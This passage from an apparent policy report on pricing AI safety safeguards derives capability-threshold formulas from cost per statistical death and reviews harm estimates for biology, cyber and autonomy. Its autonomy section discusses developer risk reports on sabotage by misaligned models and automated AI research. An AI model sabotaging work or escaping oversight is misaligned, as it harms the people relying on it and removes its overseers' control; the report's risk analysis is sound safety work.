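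A developer could also set a price internally, without a new law. Management would give the biology, cyber and autonomy teams the same price per statistical death averted and tell them to adopt every safeguard that costs less. This would at least expose large inconsistencies, such as one team rejecting a measure at $2 million per death averted while another buys one at $50 million. It would not correct a price that management had set too low, and teams competing for money would be tempted to exaggerate how much harm their safeguards avert.

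### Is an equal price fair?

The people living next to factory B can complain, like the drivers on the mountain pass, that they face more danger because protecting them is expensive. In *Risk Equity* (2000), the economist W. Kip Viscusi argues that this can be fair, and that fairness requires equal trade-offs rather than equal levels of risk. On this view, a government treats people fairly when it is willing to pay the same amount to save a life whatever the hazard. Equalizing the cost per life saved would also save more lives.

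Kniesner and Viscusi (2023) make this argument in *Promoting Equity through Equitable Risk Tradeoffs*. Risks differ between people for many reasons, including their own choices of job, home and hobby, and it is hard to say which differences are unfair. Removing the differences can also be extremely expensive or impossible, and efforts to favour particular groups can go wrong. An earlier study by Hamilton and Viscusi of over 1,173 hazardous waste sites in the US found that choosing sites for clean-up by costs and benefits would have protected people better overall and benefited disadvantaged groups more.

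Their other main example is less convincing. Orange County in North Carolina had put its existing landfill on farmland, so in fairness to farmers it proposed putting the next one beside the suburbs. It withdrew the plan after residents showed how much property tax the county would lose. Kniesner and Viscusi conclude that governments should count the cost of pursuing equity. But those residents lived in the county's most affluent development, and a farmer could fairly conclude that counting the cost protects expensive houses.

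In *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?*, Keating (2018) objects to treating death and injury as costs like any other. Serious physical harm takes away the basic abilities people need to lead any life of their own, while most benefits add to a life that is already going reasonably well. A person may accept a risk for a benefit, but society isn't one person, and the people who gain from a risky activity are often not the people it kills.

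Keating borrows an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Transmitting equipment has fallen on a television technician during a live match, and the only way to rescue him is to interrupt the broadcast for 15 minutes. If enough millions of people are watching, their combined willingness to pay for an uninterrupted match will exceed his willingness to pay for rescue. Almost everyone thinks he should be rescued anyway. No viewer's loss would be comparable to his, and Keating denies that many small disappointments add up to agony like his.

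US workplace rules sometimes follow this reasoning. *Equity and Feasibility Regulation* (Waisman, 2016) describes a limit on workers' exposure to hexavalent chromium, which causes lung cancer. On plausible assumptions, costs and benefits balanced at 10 micrograms per cubic metre of air, so a regulator with a single λ would have stopped there. The US regulator chose 5, which lowered a worker's risk of fatal lung cancer from 1 in 769 to 1 in 1,521. The reduction was worth more than $4,000 to each worker and cost each consumer less than $100.

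Viscusi's side can reply that a fixed safety budget trades lives for other lives, not for television. In the earlier table, a developer that insists on averting equal numbers of deaths could move $12 million from biology to cyber, which would avert about 1.5 fewer deaths in biology and 2.5 more in cyber. The people saved in cyber are just as separate and irreplaceable as the people lost in biology. Keating's argument is therefore a strong reason to set λ high, but a much weaker reason to let it differ between domains.

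Keating's best answer is that the budget is not fixed, so a developer that can afford to protect both groups should do so, and that its profits are not comparable to their lives. Keating defends standards that require companies to reduce serious risks as far as is "feasible", meaning as far as they can without endangering the industry. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the regulator in the chromium case, generally presumes that a rule is affordable if it costs less than 1% of an industry's revenue.

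That would force many companies to spend more, but it would not make risks equal. When the same regulator limited cotton dust, which causes a disabling lung disease, it set a general limit of 200 micrograms per cubic metre. It allowed up to 750 in weaving because the industry could not get lower there even with massive spending. Like drivers on the pass, weavers faced more danger because protecting them was harder. The equal-harm rule is closer to another standard that Keating defends, under which a regulator sets a "safe" level of risk and ignores the cost of reaching it.

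Keating also accepts ordinary cost-benefit reasoning for replaceable property. In one old case, a ship stayed tied to a dock during a storm and damaged it, and the court made the shipowner pay. Staying was the right decision, because the ship was in greater danger than the dock and money could repair the damage. By the same logic, the cost rule would suit most cyberattacks, which cause financial losses, but not biological weapons. Keating's position therefore supports different rules for different harms, and gives little support for using one rule in every domain.

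The importance of the fairness objection for AI depends on who is exposed to each risk. If biological, cyber and autonomy risks all fell evenly on everyone, the split that minimizes total deaths would also minimize each person's chance of dying. Equalizing marginal costs would then be in everyone's interest, and nobody would be sacrificed for anyone else. The objection applies again if the risks fall on different people, for example if cyberattacks mainly kill hospital patients.

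People do seem to care how risk is spread among them. In a survey about environmental health risks (Cropper, Krupnick and Raich, *Preferences for Equality in Environmental Outcomes*, 2016), the average respondent would accept a 22% higher average risk if everyone shared it equally. But equal expected harm in each domain would do nothing for hospital patients if they still bore most of the cyber risk. Kniesner and Viscusi would instead allow a higher price for protecting disadvantaged groups, as long as it is explicit and the same in every agency. A regulator could likewise pay more to protect hospital patients, but it would have to decide how much more and defend that figure in public.

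## Turning the cost rule into a capability threshold

A capability threshold sets when a whole safeguard package starts, so a developer can't buy protection dollar by dollar. But the developer can spend slightly more or less in each domain by starting the package slightly earlier or later. To apply the equal-marginal-cost rule, the developer can compare the cost of running the safeguards for the extra time with the harm this averts.

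Suppose a package costs $120 million a year and halves the expected harm in its domain. While expected harm is 10 statistical deaths a year, a month of protection costs $10 million and averts about 0.4 deaths, or $24 million per death averted. A developer willing to pay up to $10 million per death averted should wait. Once models are capable enough to raise expected harm to 24 deaths a year, a month of protection averts one death for $10 million, and the developer should start the package.

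In symbols, running a package costs k per year and averts e × H, which is worth λ × e × H at the price of risk. The developer should start when the two are equal:

λeH = k, or H = k / (λe).

The same result follows from minimizing total cost. If the package starts at time T and runs to the end of the period, S, the total cost of harm and safeguards is

∫₀ᵀ λH dt + ∫ᵀˢ [k + λ(1 − e)H] dt.

The derivative of the total with respect to T is λeH(T) − k. This is negative while H is low, so delay lowers the total, and positive once H has passed the trigger. The argument assumes that H keeps rising. If H later fell, for example because defenders caught up, the developer should stop the package once H was below the trigger again.

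The developer then sets the threshold at the capability where H reaches k/(λe), just as it would use the capability where H reaches h under the equal-harm rule.

### When the two rules agree

With one λ for every domain, the triggers are equal only if k/e is the same across domains, though the costs can differ. A package that costs $100 million and removes 40% of harm has the same trigger as one that costs $200 million and removes 80%. On the county's two roads, each barrier halved deaths, so only the difference in cost mattered.

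When k/e differs across safeguards, the cheap and effective ones should start at lower expected harm. Under the equal-harm rule, they start only when expected harm reaches the common limit, however little they cost.

One-off costs need separate treatment, because a developer that starts early still pays them only once, just sooner. Jenkins, Kuo and Harberger (2011), in *Scale, Timing, Length and Inter-Dependencies in Project Selection*, consider projects such as road improvements, whose benefits grow with traffic. A government should postpone the work as long as a year's interest on the construction cost exceeds the benefit lost by waiting that year. So k should include running costs plus interest on one-off costs.

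If the $120 million package also needs a secure facility that costs $100 million, interest at 5% adds $5 million a year and raises the trigger from 24 deaths a year to 25. If the facility lasts only five years, its yearly cost including replacement is about $23 million, and the trigger rises to nearly 29. Jenkins and colleagues include expected changes in construction cost in the comparison, which favor building later if prices are falling and sooner if they are rising.

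The Netherlands has a working version of this rule for flood defences, where nearly all the cost is one-off. *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas* (Eijgenraam, 2009) shows that the expected yearly loss from flooding should stay close to the yearly cost of a standard investment in the dike. If two areas would suffer the same damage in a flood but one has a dike twice as long, the area with the longer dike should have twice the flood probability. Every area would have the same flood probability if costs rose in proportion to potential damage, but Eijgenraam found almost no correlation between the two.

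Dutch law had been based on an older solution from 1956, which returned each dike to a fixed flood probability after every investment. That solution ignored economic growth, which increases the expected loss at a given flood probability. AI thresholds could become outdated in a similar way. If a developer sets a threshold as a fixed test score and the number of people able to misuse its models then doubles, the expected harm at that score may also double.

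### Three domains, two rules

All the numbers in the following example are invented. Expected harm under existing safeguards starts at one statistical death a year in each domain and doubles every six months, reaching 1,024 a year after five years. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites estimates that training compute has also doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, although harm need not grow at the same rate.

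The packages differ widely in cost. The price of risk is $10 million per death. For a fair comparison, the equal-harm limit is set so that both rules cost the same over the five years.

| | CBRN | Cyber | Autonomy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly package cost, k | $50m | $600m | $2,000m | |
| Effectiveness, e | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Cost rule: deaths a year at trigger | 6.25 | 120 | 400 | |
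| Month of trigger | 16 | 41 | 52 | |
| Spending over five years | $184m | $928m | $1,356m | $2,468m |
| Deaths averted | 587 | 326 | 225 | 1,138 |
| Equal-harm rule: deaths a year at trigger | 282 | 282 | 282 | |
| Month of trigger | 49 | 49 | 49 | |
| Spending over five years | $47m | $559m | $1,863m | $2,468m |
| Deaths averted | 428 | 268 | 268 | 964 |
| Cost per death averted at trigger | $0.22m | $4.3m | $14.2m | |

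Harm follows the same path in all three domains, so the cost rule's triggers differ only because k/e differs. For the same money, the cost rule averts 174 more deaths.

This example tests Koessler and colleagues' claim that equal limits lead to a consistent allocation of safety resources. At the common limit, averting one more death costs 64 times as much in autonomy as in CBRN. If the developer started the autonomy package one month later, it would save $167 million and about 12 more people would die. With that money it could start the CBRN package 40 months earlier, which would avert about 161 deaths. An allocation that leaves such an exchange available isn't consistent in the economist's sense. Equal limits would be consistent in this sense only if k/e were the same in every domain.

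Koessler and colleagues say that developers or regulators can account for higher mitigation costs by making a limit less strict. Doing this domain by domain leads to unequal limits.

Their comparison, though, was with capability thresholds set without any risk estimates, and the equal-harm rule does well against those. It averts 85% as many deaths as the cost rule. Three-quarters of the harm in the example comes in the final year, and under the equal-harm rule every package runs for almost all of that year. A developer that spent the whole $2,468 million on autonomy would avert only about 303 deaths.

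Dutch flood policy was based on a similar comparison. In 2008 a government committee recommended making the flood standard at least ten times stricter in every area, at an estimated cost of €11.5 billion. In *Economically Efficient Standards to Protect the Netherlands Against Flooding*, Eijgenraam, Kind and colleagues (2014) found that only three regions needed stricter standards, at a cost of €3.7 billion. Every investment in those regions would return at least 5.5% of its cost in its first year. The average in the other areas was 1%, so they recommended postponing the work there. The government accepted the conclusion in 2012. Like an equal-harm rule, the committee's proposal disregarded what each improvement cost, though it would not have equalized harm because the areas started from different standards.

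### Who is left with more risk

The cost rule's obvious drawback is that it allows much more expected harm from some risks than from others. In the example, the developer acts on biological risk at 6.25 expected deaths a year but doesn't act on autonomy risk until it reaches 400, 64 times as many. As with the two roads, changing λ would leave this ratio the same. At the US Department of Transportation's $14.2 million per death, the triggers would fall to about 4.4, 85 and 282 expected deaths a year.

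Over the whole five years, the difference is smaller than the triggers suggest. The cost rule leaves 513 deaths from autonomy, against 470 under the equal-harm rule, but fewer deaths in cyber (412 instead of 470) and CBRN (151 instead of 309). If the same people face all three risks, the cost rule makes them safer overall. If different people face them, it leads to 43 more deaths among those exposed to autonomy risk and 217 fewer among the others.

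A regulator could protect the people exposed to autonomy risk by using a higher λ for some kinds of death. A survey for the Dutch flood project put the value of a statistical life at about €6 million for floods, compared with €2.5 million for road accidents. People felt that they had no control over flood protection and that it was the government's job. If the public similarly valued averting deaths from autonomous AI at 2.4 times the usual amount, the autonomy trigger would fall from 400 to 167 deaths a year. The regulator would need evidence of this preference, because otherwise advocates for any domain could ask for a higher λ.

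The formula also delays safeguards that are less effective or more expensive. A developer doubles a package's trigger if it halves the package's effectiveness or convinces a regulator that the package costs twice as much. In the example, either change would postpone the package by six months. Unlike the equal-harm rule, the formula therefore gives a company that dislikes a safeguard a reason to exaggerate its cost and little reason to look for a cheaper version.

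Packages that start at the same level of harm still leave different amounts of harm. When they start at 282 deaths a year, the CBRN package leaves about 56, while the cyber and autonomy packages each leave about 141. A developer could instead equalize the harm that remains once each package starts. To leave 100 deaths a year in each domain, it would start the cyber and autonomy packages at 200 and the CBRN package at 500. The most effective package would then start at the highest level of harm, which is hard to defend. Adding a common ceiling on harm to the cost rule would be a more sensible way to limit the gap between triggers, although it would raise the cost per death averted.

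### How errors move the trigger

Both rules need an estimate of H, but the cost rule also needs k and e. In the example, harm grows tenfold in about 20 months, so a tenfold error in H or k moves a trigger by that much. Errors in H and k can cancel, but if the developer underestimates H and overestimates k, both errors delay the package, and two tenfold errors delay it by about 40 months.

Errors of this size are realistic. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses expected harm to compare companies' cyber thresholds. It bases its calculation on an estimate of worldwide cybercrime losses that has a roughly tenfold confidence interval. Its figures for how much different access restrictions reduce harm are assumptions without a published source.

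The capability tests also add uncertainty. One model completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in two of ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate of about 3% to 56%. If harm rose in proportion to that rate, the range would cover about 25 months of growth in the example. For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues base the threshold on whether a model speeds up AI progress rather than on expected harm, because the possible harms have no single pathway that they could model. Neither rule can produce an autonomy threshold without a value for H.

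Errors in estimating H distort the allocation between domains only if they differ from one domain to another. If every estimate is ten times too low, every package starts late, but they all start at the same true cost per death averted, as if λ had been set too low. When Eijgenraam, Kind and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations of the Dutch case with different assumptions, the 80% confidence interval for an efficient flood standard spanned a factor of five on average, but the proportions between areas stayed stable. AI developers probably can't count on the same stability, because estimates of biological attacks and of loss of control have much less in common than flood estimates for neighbouring areas, which share many assumptions about economic growth and damage.

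For an error of the same factor, starting the package late usually causes a larger net loss than starting it early. Suppose the developer underestimates cyber harm tenfold. The package then doesn't start within the five years, which saves $928 million but allows 326 deaths that it would have averted. At $10 million per death, the net loss is about $2.3 billion. If the developer overestimates harm tenfold, it starts the package 20 months early, spends an extra $997 million and averts another 39 deaths, for a net loss of about $0.6 billion.

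A developer can allow for this by averaging its possible estimates of H instead of using the most likely one. If its best guess is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low, the average is about five times the best guess. The package should then start about 14 months earlier than it would under the best guess alone.

Mistakes about effectiveness tend to work in the other direction. A package that the developer believes is 50% effective can be at most twice as effective as that, but it could easily be only a tenth as effective. If the cyber package removed only 5% of harm, starting it at 120 deaths a year would cost $928 million and avert about 33 deaths, or $28 million per death averted. It would make sense to test the package on a small scale before harm reached the trigger.

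The cost rule needs more inputs, but where safeguards are cheap it can be less vulnerable to errors in H because its trigger is low. If the developer underestimates CBRN harm tenfold, the cost rule starts the package at a true level of 62.5 deaths a year, in month 36, and about 32 more people die than with a correct estimate. The equal-harm rule would not start the package within the five years, and there would be about 428 extra deaths.

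The example also assumes that each package's cost stays constant, which is doubtful. The benefits lost when safeguards block legitimate work are likely to grow as models become more useful and more people rely on them. If k doubled every year, the CBRN package would start in month 32 instead of month 16, and the other two wouldn't start within the five years. If k grew as fast as H, harm would never reach the trigger. A threshold based on costs therefore needs regular revision, and a developer that publishes one should also publish the path it assumes for k.

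### Preparing early and waiting for information

A developer can't start a package on the day that harm reaches k/(λe) unless the package is ready. If preparation takes six months and harm doubles in that time, the developer has to set the capability threshold at half the calculated level. In the example, the three thresholds would fall to about 3, 60 and 200 deaths a year. An equal-harm threshold would need the same adjustment.

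The Dutch face a more extreme version of this problem because major flood works can take 20 years or more to complete. Eijgenraam therefore recommends setting the legal standard so that action begins well before expected losses reach the highest economically acceptable level.

Safety research also takes time. In Gan's model of an AI developer, this research builds up knowledge that makes every later AI model less dangerous. In one scenario, that knowledge must reduce the final AI model's monthly chance of catastrophe by a factor of about 57. This takes at least 17 months, even if the developer devotes all its computing power to safety research. The trigger formula would start such research too late, because it counts only the harm averted while a safeguard is running, and most of the benefit of research comes afterwards.

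Gan also points out that better models may make research more productive, which is a reason to postpone it. A month of research could provide more protection if done later, but the public would have less protection in the meantime. Which effect is larger depends on how fast research improves, and nobody has measured how much risk a given amount of research reduces.

Uncertainty can justify waiting even after a policy's expected benefits exceed its costs. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, gives the example of a pollution policy that costs an unrecoverable $2 billion and has expected benefits of $2.5 billion. The pollution is equally likely to turn out half as damaging as it now appears or one and a half times as damaging. Waiting ten years to learn which is worth about $87 million more than acting now, because society can avoid spending the $2 billion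 if the damage turns out to be low. When Pindyck lets the government act at any time, uncertainty can greatly raise the benefits needed to justify adoption. In his main case, they must be more than twice the costs.

Either of two changes to the first example reverses its conclusion. Acting now is better by $98 million if the government can recover 90% of the cost by cancelling the policy, and by $162 million if the pollution lasts longer and its damage is harder to undo.

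Most AI safeguards resemble these two modified cases more than the original one. A developer can stop the spending by switching off a misuse filter or reducing human review, but nobody can reverse a death. So uncertainty gives little reason to wait beyond H = k/(λe) for packages that consist mainly of running costs. It gives a stronger reason when the developer must make a large investment it can't recover, such as building a specialised secure data centre. Even then, waiting is useful only if the developer expects to learn something in the meantime.

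### How strong each package should be

The developer can choose how strong to make the package as well as when to start it, and the same price of risk applies to both decisions. When expected harm is 100 deaths a year, removing one more percentage point of that harm averts one death a year. At a λ of $10 million, the developer should keep strengthening the package as long as the next percentage point costs less than $10 million a year. When expected harm is 1,000 deaths a year, it should be willing to pay up to $100 million a year for each point.

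Jenkins and colleagues recommend treating each increase in a project's size as a separate project. They compare six possible heights for an irrigation dam when money could earn 10% elsewhere. The second-tallest dam is a better choice than the tallest, which returns 10.8% on its whole cost but only 9% on the last increase in height. A developer can judge the parts of a safeguard package in the same way.

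Suppose the $50 million CBRN package consists of a filter that costs $10 million a year and removes 60% of harm, and human review that costs $40 million and removes another 20% of the original harm. The developer can give each part its own trigger:

- Filter: 10 / (10 × 0.6) = 1.7 deaths a year, in month 4.
- Human review: 40 / (10 × 0.2) = 20 deaths a year, in month 26.

If the filter and the review started together, they would have one trigger at 6.25 deaths a year. Starting them separately averts the same 587 deaths over five years but costs $160 million instead of $184 million. The filter runs for longer, and the expensive review starts only when there is enough harm to justify it.

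Splitting doesn't help if the second part costs less per unit of effectiveness than the first, as when a monitoring system is expensive to set up but cheap to extend. The developer should then start both parts together, at a trigger calculated from their combined k and e.

A developer with several levels of safeguards needs several capability thresholds in each domain. Anterola and colleagues propose a series of thresholds for cyber, each placed where models gain a new kind of ability. The first is reached when tests show that a model can sometimes complete a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network without help. Higher ones concern finding real vulnerabilities and breaking into well-defended systems. Under the cost rule, a developer would also ask how much protection each additional set of safeguards adds, and might put the thresholds elsewhere.

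Whether timing and strength affect each other depends on how costs rise. Pindyck shows that if both the costs and the benefits of reducing pollution are proportional to the reduction, any worthwhile reduction should be made in full, and the best starting date doesn't depend on its size. If each further reduction costs more, the government has to choose the date and size together. In one such example, a government acting immediately would cut emissions by only about 36%, but it would do better to wait and then cut by about 71% if the damage proves high, or by 1% if it proves low. AI safeguards probably follow the second pattern, because the misuse that gets past a cheap filter is likely to be the hardest to stop.

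A pause in development leaves less room for adjustment. Suppose it would cost $20 billion a year and remove 95% of autonomy risk. Compared with no new safeguards, it becomes worthwhile at

20,000 / (10 × 0.95) = 2,105 deaths a year.

But the developer already has the $2 billion package that removes half the risk. Moving from that package to a pause costs another $18 billion and removes another 45% of the original harm, so the relevant trigger is

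18,000 / (10 × 0.45) = 4,000 deaths a year.

Between 2,105 and 4,000, a pause is better than doing nothing but worse than keeping the existing package. A developer that used 2,105 as its threshold would pause too soon, given its own price of risk. If it could pause only its most dangerous training runs, that intermediate option might be worth adopting much earlier.

The formula also treats a pause too much like a filter. Gan distinguishes the danger of having a model in use from that of training a more capable one. While it lasts, a development pause removes only the danger from training, so its effectiveness depends on how much of the risk comes from models already in use. A pause also delays the growth of H and gives safety researchers more time. Since e × H captures neither benefit, a developer considering a pause needs to compare how harm would develop over time with and without it.

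## How much harm is expected in each domain

So far, this report has used invented values for H, the yearly expected harm when a threshold fires. Since 2025, researchers have published real estimates for biological attacks and some kinds of cyberattack. For autonomy, developers and their reviewers mostly describe the expected harm in words rather than numbers.

### Biology

The largest survey of expert opinion is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments), how likely it was that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The experts' median answer was 0.3%, which rose to 1.5% when they assumed that AI could match a top team of virologists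 at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The same assumption raised the superforecasters' median from 0.38% to 0.7%.

To convert the experts' figures into statistical deaths, suppose that every such epidemic kills exactly 100,000 people:

- Without the AI capability: 0.003 × 100,000 = 300 deaths a year.
- With it: 0.015 × 100,000 = 1,500 deaths a year.

The capability adds 1,200 expected deaths a year. This estimate is low because it assumes that each epidemic kills 100,000 people, the minimum for an epidemic to count. If the average epidemic killed 2.5 million people instead, the same probabilities would give 30,000 added deaths a year. H is therefore 25 times larger under the second assumption, and the institute's question doesn't specify an average death toll.

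The institute also asked how much safeguards would reduce the risk. In a scenario where AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise an influenza virus, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. The two measures would together remove 68% of the total risk, or 89% of the part that AI added. A developer can't attribute the whole reduction to its own safeguards, since it has no power over DNA sellers.

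It is unclear how far to trust forecasts that depend on a test score. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the survey then implied a yearly risk of 1.5%. Later that year, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters a very similar question for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, and the median answer was 0.3%. The two panels differed, and the later question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage, which should have pushed the answer up. A developer that calculated H from the first survey would still have got five times the second panel's figure.

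That panel also predicted the result of a laboratory trial. Active Site, a non-profit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt three basic tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, while others also had AI models from the summer of 2025. The median forecaster expected 12% of the first group and 27% of the second to complete all three tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, and the difference was not statistically significant. After seeing these results, the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their median forecast for a large outbreak from 0.3% to 0.2%.

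The trial is reassuring about the models of mid-2025 but much less informative about those of late 2026. The forecasters' median would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and only 5% without it.

The medians also don't show how widely the panel disagreed. In the first round, a quarter of the panel put the yearly risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more. At 100,000 deaths per outbreak, a risk of 0.005% means 5 expected deaths a year, and a risk of 1% means 1,000.

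### From a lab skill to deaths per year

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) comes closest to the function that the equal-harm rule needs, which would convert a capability into deaths per year. It considers only "lone wolf" attacks, in which an individual or very small group engineers a virus to cause an epidemic. The calculation starts with the number of people who have some relevant education, then estimates how many could make a virus, how many of those would get past the police and other obstacles, how many would try in a given year, how often a release would become an epidemic, and how many people the epidemic would kill.

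The capability threshold has two parts. In a controlled trial, AI must raise the share of science graduates who can synthesise an influenza virus by ten percentage points. It must also help them write attack plans that a panel of security experts considers satisfactory. Righetti estimates the effect before any new safeguards:

| | Today's baseline | AI past the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| People able to carry out such an attack | 89,000 | 981,000 |
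| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% | 1.05% |
| Deaths a year, median | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| Deaths a year, 90% range | 146 to 35,000 | 1,200 to 305,000 |

Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the calculation and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate also started at 2,000 deaths a year but rose only to 8,000, with a range of 550 to 250,000.

Righetti's central figures are medians of many simulated outcomes. Expected harm is an average, so a long upper tail raises it above the median. If the uncertainty is roughly lognormal (symmetric on a logarithmic scale), the ranges imply averages of about 8,000 deaths a year at baseline and 58,000 past the threshold, around four times the medians. A developer that used the median as H would therefore underestimate expected harm, and its threshold would trigger too late.

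Much of the uncertainty comes from intent, which capability tests don't measure. Very few people want to start an epidemic, and Righetti tries several ways of guessing how few. Past attempts to get hold of weapons of mass destruction suggest about one attempt per 100 million people a year. The rate of assassination attempts on US presidents suggests ten times as many. Some of the forecasters surveyed gave figures so much higher that Righetti suspects they misread the question.

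The effects of intent and ability also multiply. In Righetti's model, the total stays below 10,000 deaths a year if only science graduates' laboratory success rate rises, to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their rate of attempts rises, to one per million. If both rise, the total exceeds 100,000. If AI makes an attack easier, more people may think it worth trying, so a trial that measures only skill will tend to understate the harm.

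These estimates don't give H for the whole CBRN domain. Righetti leaves out anthrax and attacks by states, and neither Righetti nor the forecasting surveys estimate deaths from chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. The estimates also describe capabilities before new mitigations, while H should reflect the safeguards actually running, which can be weaker than a developer believes. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that for eleven months its biological-weapon filters had not covered its contractors' conversations with its models.

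### Cyber

Cyberattacks happen every day, so modellers have real frequencies and losses to start from. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models, ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by states. Each multiplies four quantities:

expected loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

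Their fullest example is ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses, in which criminals steal a company's data, encrypt its systems and demand payment. Without useful help from AI, they assume ten groups of about ten people each, making 200 attempts per group a year. An attempt succeeds 6.4% of the time and costs the victim about $0.8 million:

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million a year.

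The success rate is low because criminals must complete every step of a long attack. Someone with a 90% chance of completing each of ten steps will complete all ten only 35% of the time. AI that makes several steps a little more reliable can therefore raise the overall rate considerably. The damage consists of about $650,000 in recovery costs and $165,000 in ransom. The ransom figure is averaged across all victims, about 30% of whom pay, with an average payment of $550,000.

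To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues asked cybersecurity experts what each quantity would become if attackers had an AI model that could solve a particular hacking problem. They repeated this for harder problems, then drew thousands of combinations from the answers to get a range of losses. Human experts gave estimates only for the small-business case, and nine of the 43 approached agreed to take part. For the other eight cases, an AI system simulated five different experts.

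The published dollar ranges for the small-business case also come from the simulated experts. At the US Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million per statistical death, these ranges convert to equivalent deaths as follows.

| AI available to attackers | Low end (5th percentile) | Most likely | High end (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of October 2025 | $9 million, or 0.6 deaths | $103 million, or 7 deaths | $1.7 billion, or 123 deaths |
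| AI that reliably solves every problem in the two tests used | $30 million, or 2 deaths | $196 million, or 14 deaths | $2.9 billion, or 205 deaths |

The $1 million difference between the $102 million baseline and the $103 million in the first row is not a reliable estimate of the harm AI adds. The baseline is a product of best guesses, while the $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution whose average is well above it. The nine human experts also expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did, in places more than ten times as large. Since models have improved so much since October 2025, the second row is probably the better guide to the present.

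Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Two of the nine models show current AI reducing harm, partly because the simulated experts predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly because their ranges were narrower than the baseline's, which cut off the upper tail. The models also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to AI and that defenders don't respond, and both assumptions raise the estimates. In the other direction, the models count only economic losses and handle rare, very large attacks poorly.

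Scope matters more than any of these. The ten ransomware groups have about 100 members, from a pool that Murray and colleagues put at roughly 3,000 people. If the rest did similar damage, the baseline would be about $3 billion a year, or 215 statistical deaths. Total losses from cybercrime are hundreds of billions of dollars. If they were $500 billion and AI raised them by a tenth, the added harm would equal 3,500 statistical deaths a year. An estimate of expected harm from AI in cyber could therefore defensibly be seven statistical deaths or 3,500, depending on how much of the domain it covers. Adding up the nine models wouldn't settle the figure, because the team narrowed each scenario to make it easier to estimate.

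Realized harm can be much smaller than an AI's capability would suggest, as a hypothetical case illustrates. Suppose security researchers use AI to find two critical flaws in software that runs most of the world's websites, and its maintainers release emergency fixes. News of the flaws gets out early, and some large sites limit access for a few days for fear of AI-assisted attacks. Attackers break into a few unpatched servers, but no mass exploitation follows.

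AI has helped to find a way into a large share of the web, but the people who found the flaws reported them, and site owners have a patch to install. In the four-part formula, the number of potential targets is enormous while the number of successful attacks stays small. Someone judging by capability alone would expect a disaster. One lucky outcome wouldn't prove that the expected harm was low, and the precautions would have costs. But a threshold that is triggered when a model can find such flaws is a poor guide to H unless someone also estimates who will find them first and how quickly everyone else will patch.

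### Autonomy

The main published judgements of harm from misaligned systems come from Anthropic's risk reports, which give their headline ratings in words rather than numbers. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., October 2025) put the risk that autonomous actions by misaligned models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic again called the risk "very low but not negligible" for Claude Opus 4.6.

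In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) adds that Anthropic thought its arguments would probably still support "very low", but chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. So the change may reflect greater uncertainty more than a higher best guess. A numerical estimate with a range would show how much each had changed.

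The wording is consistent with very different values of H. Suppose, for illustration, that the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people. A yearly chance of one in a million would mean 8,000 statistical deaths a year, the same number Righetti's reviewers gave for biology. A chance of one in 10,000 would mean 800,000. Most people would call either chance "very low". If the catastrophe killed only 100,000 people, the same two chances would give 0.1 and 10 deaths a year.

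Expected harm is even harder to estimate for automated AI research, because faster research harms nobody directly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, treats it separately from sabotage by misaligned models. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed that part of the report, in which Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 or any weaker Anthropic model automating research was very low. Anthropic reasoned that a model unable to do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company could not pose much risk of this kind.

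Anthropic's models had reached the top of most of its tests for autonomy, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that this did not adequately support the rating. The employees may be able to say whether a model can replace a junior colleague, but they have no special knowledge of how likely a catastrophe becomes once it can.

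The August report doesn't seem to have closed that gap. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the report, says the rating for automated research stayed at "low" but with noticeably less conviction, again because the best tests had stopped distinguishing between models. METR's account gives the February rating as "very low", so the two sources disagree about where the rating started. Benzinga reports that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's production systems, and that Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

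Those are measurements of research speed. To convert them to H, someone would have to estimate how much an increase in speed raises the chance of a catastrophe, how much it also speeds up safety work, and how many people the catastrophe would kill. For much the same reason, Anterola and colleagues left expected harm out of their threshold for automated research.
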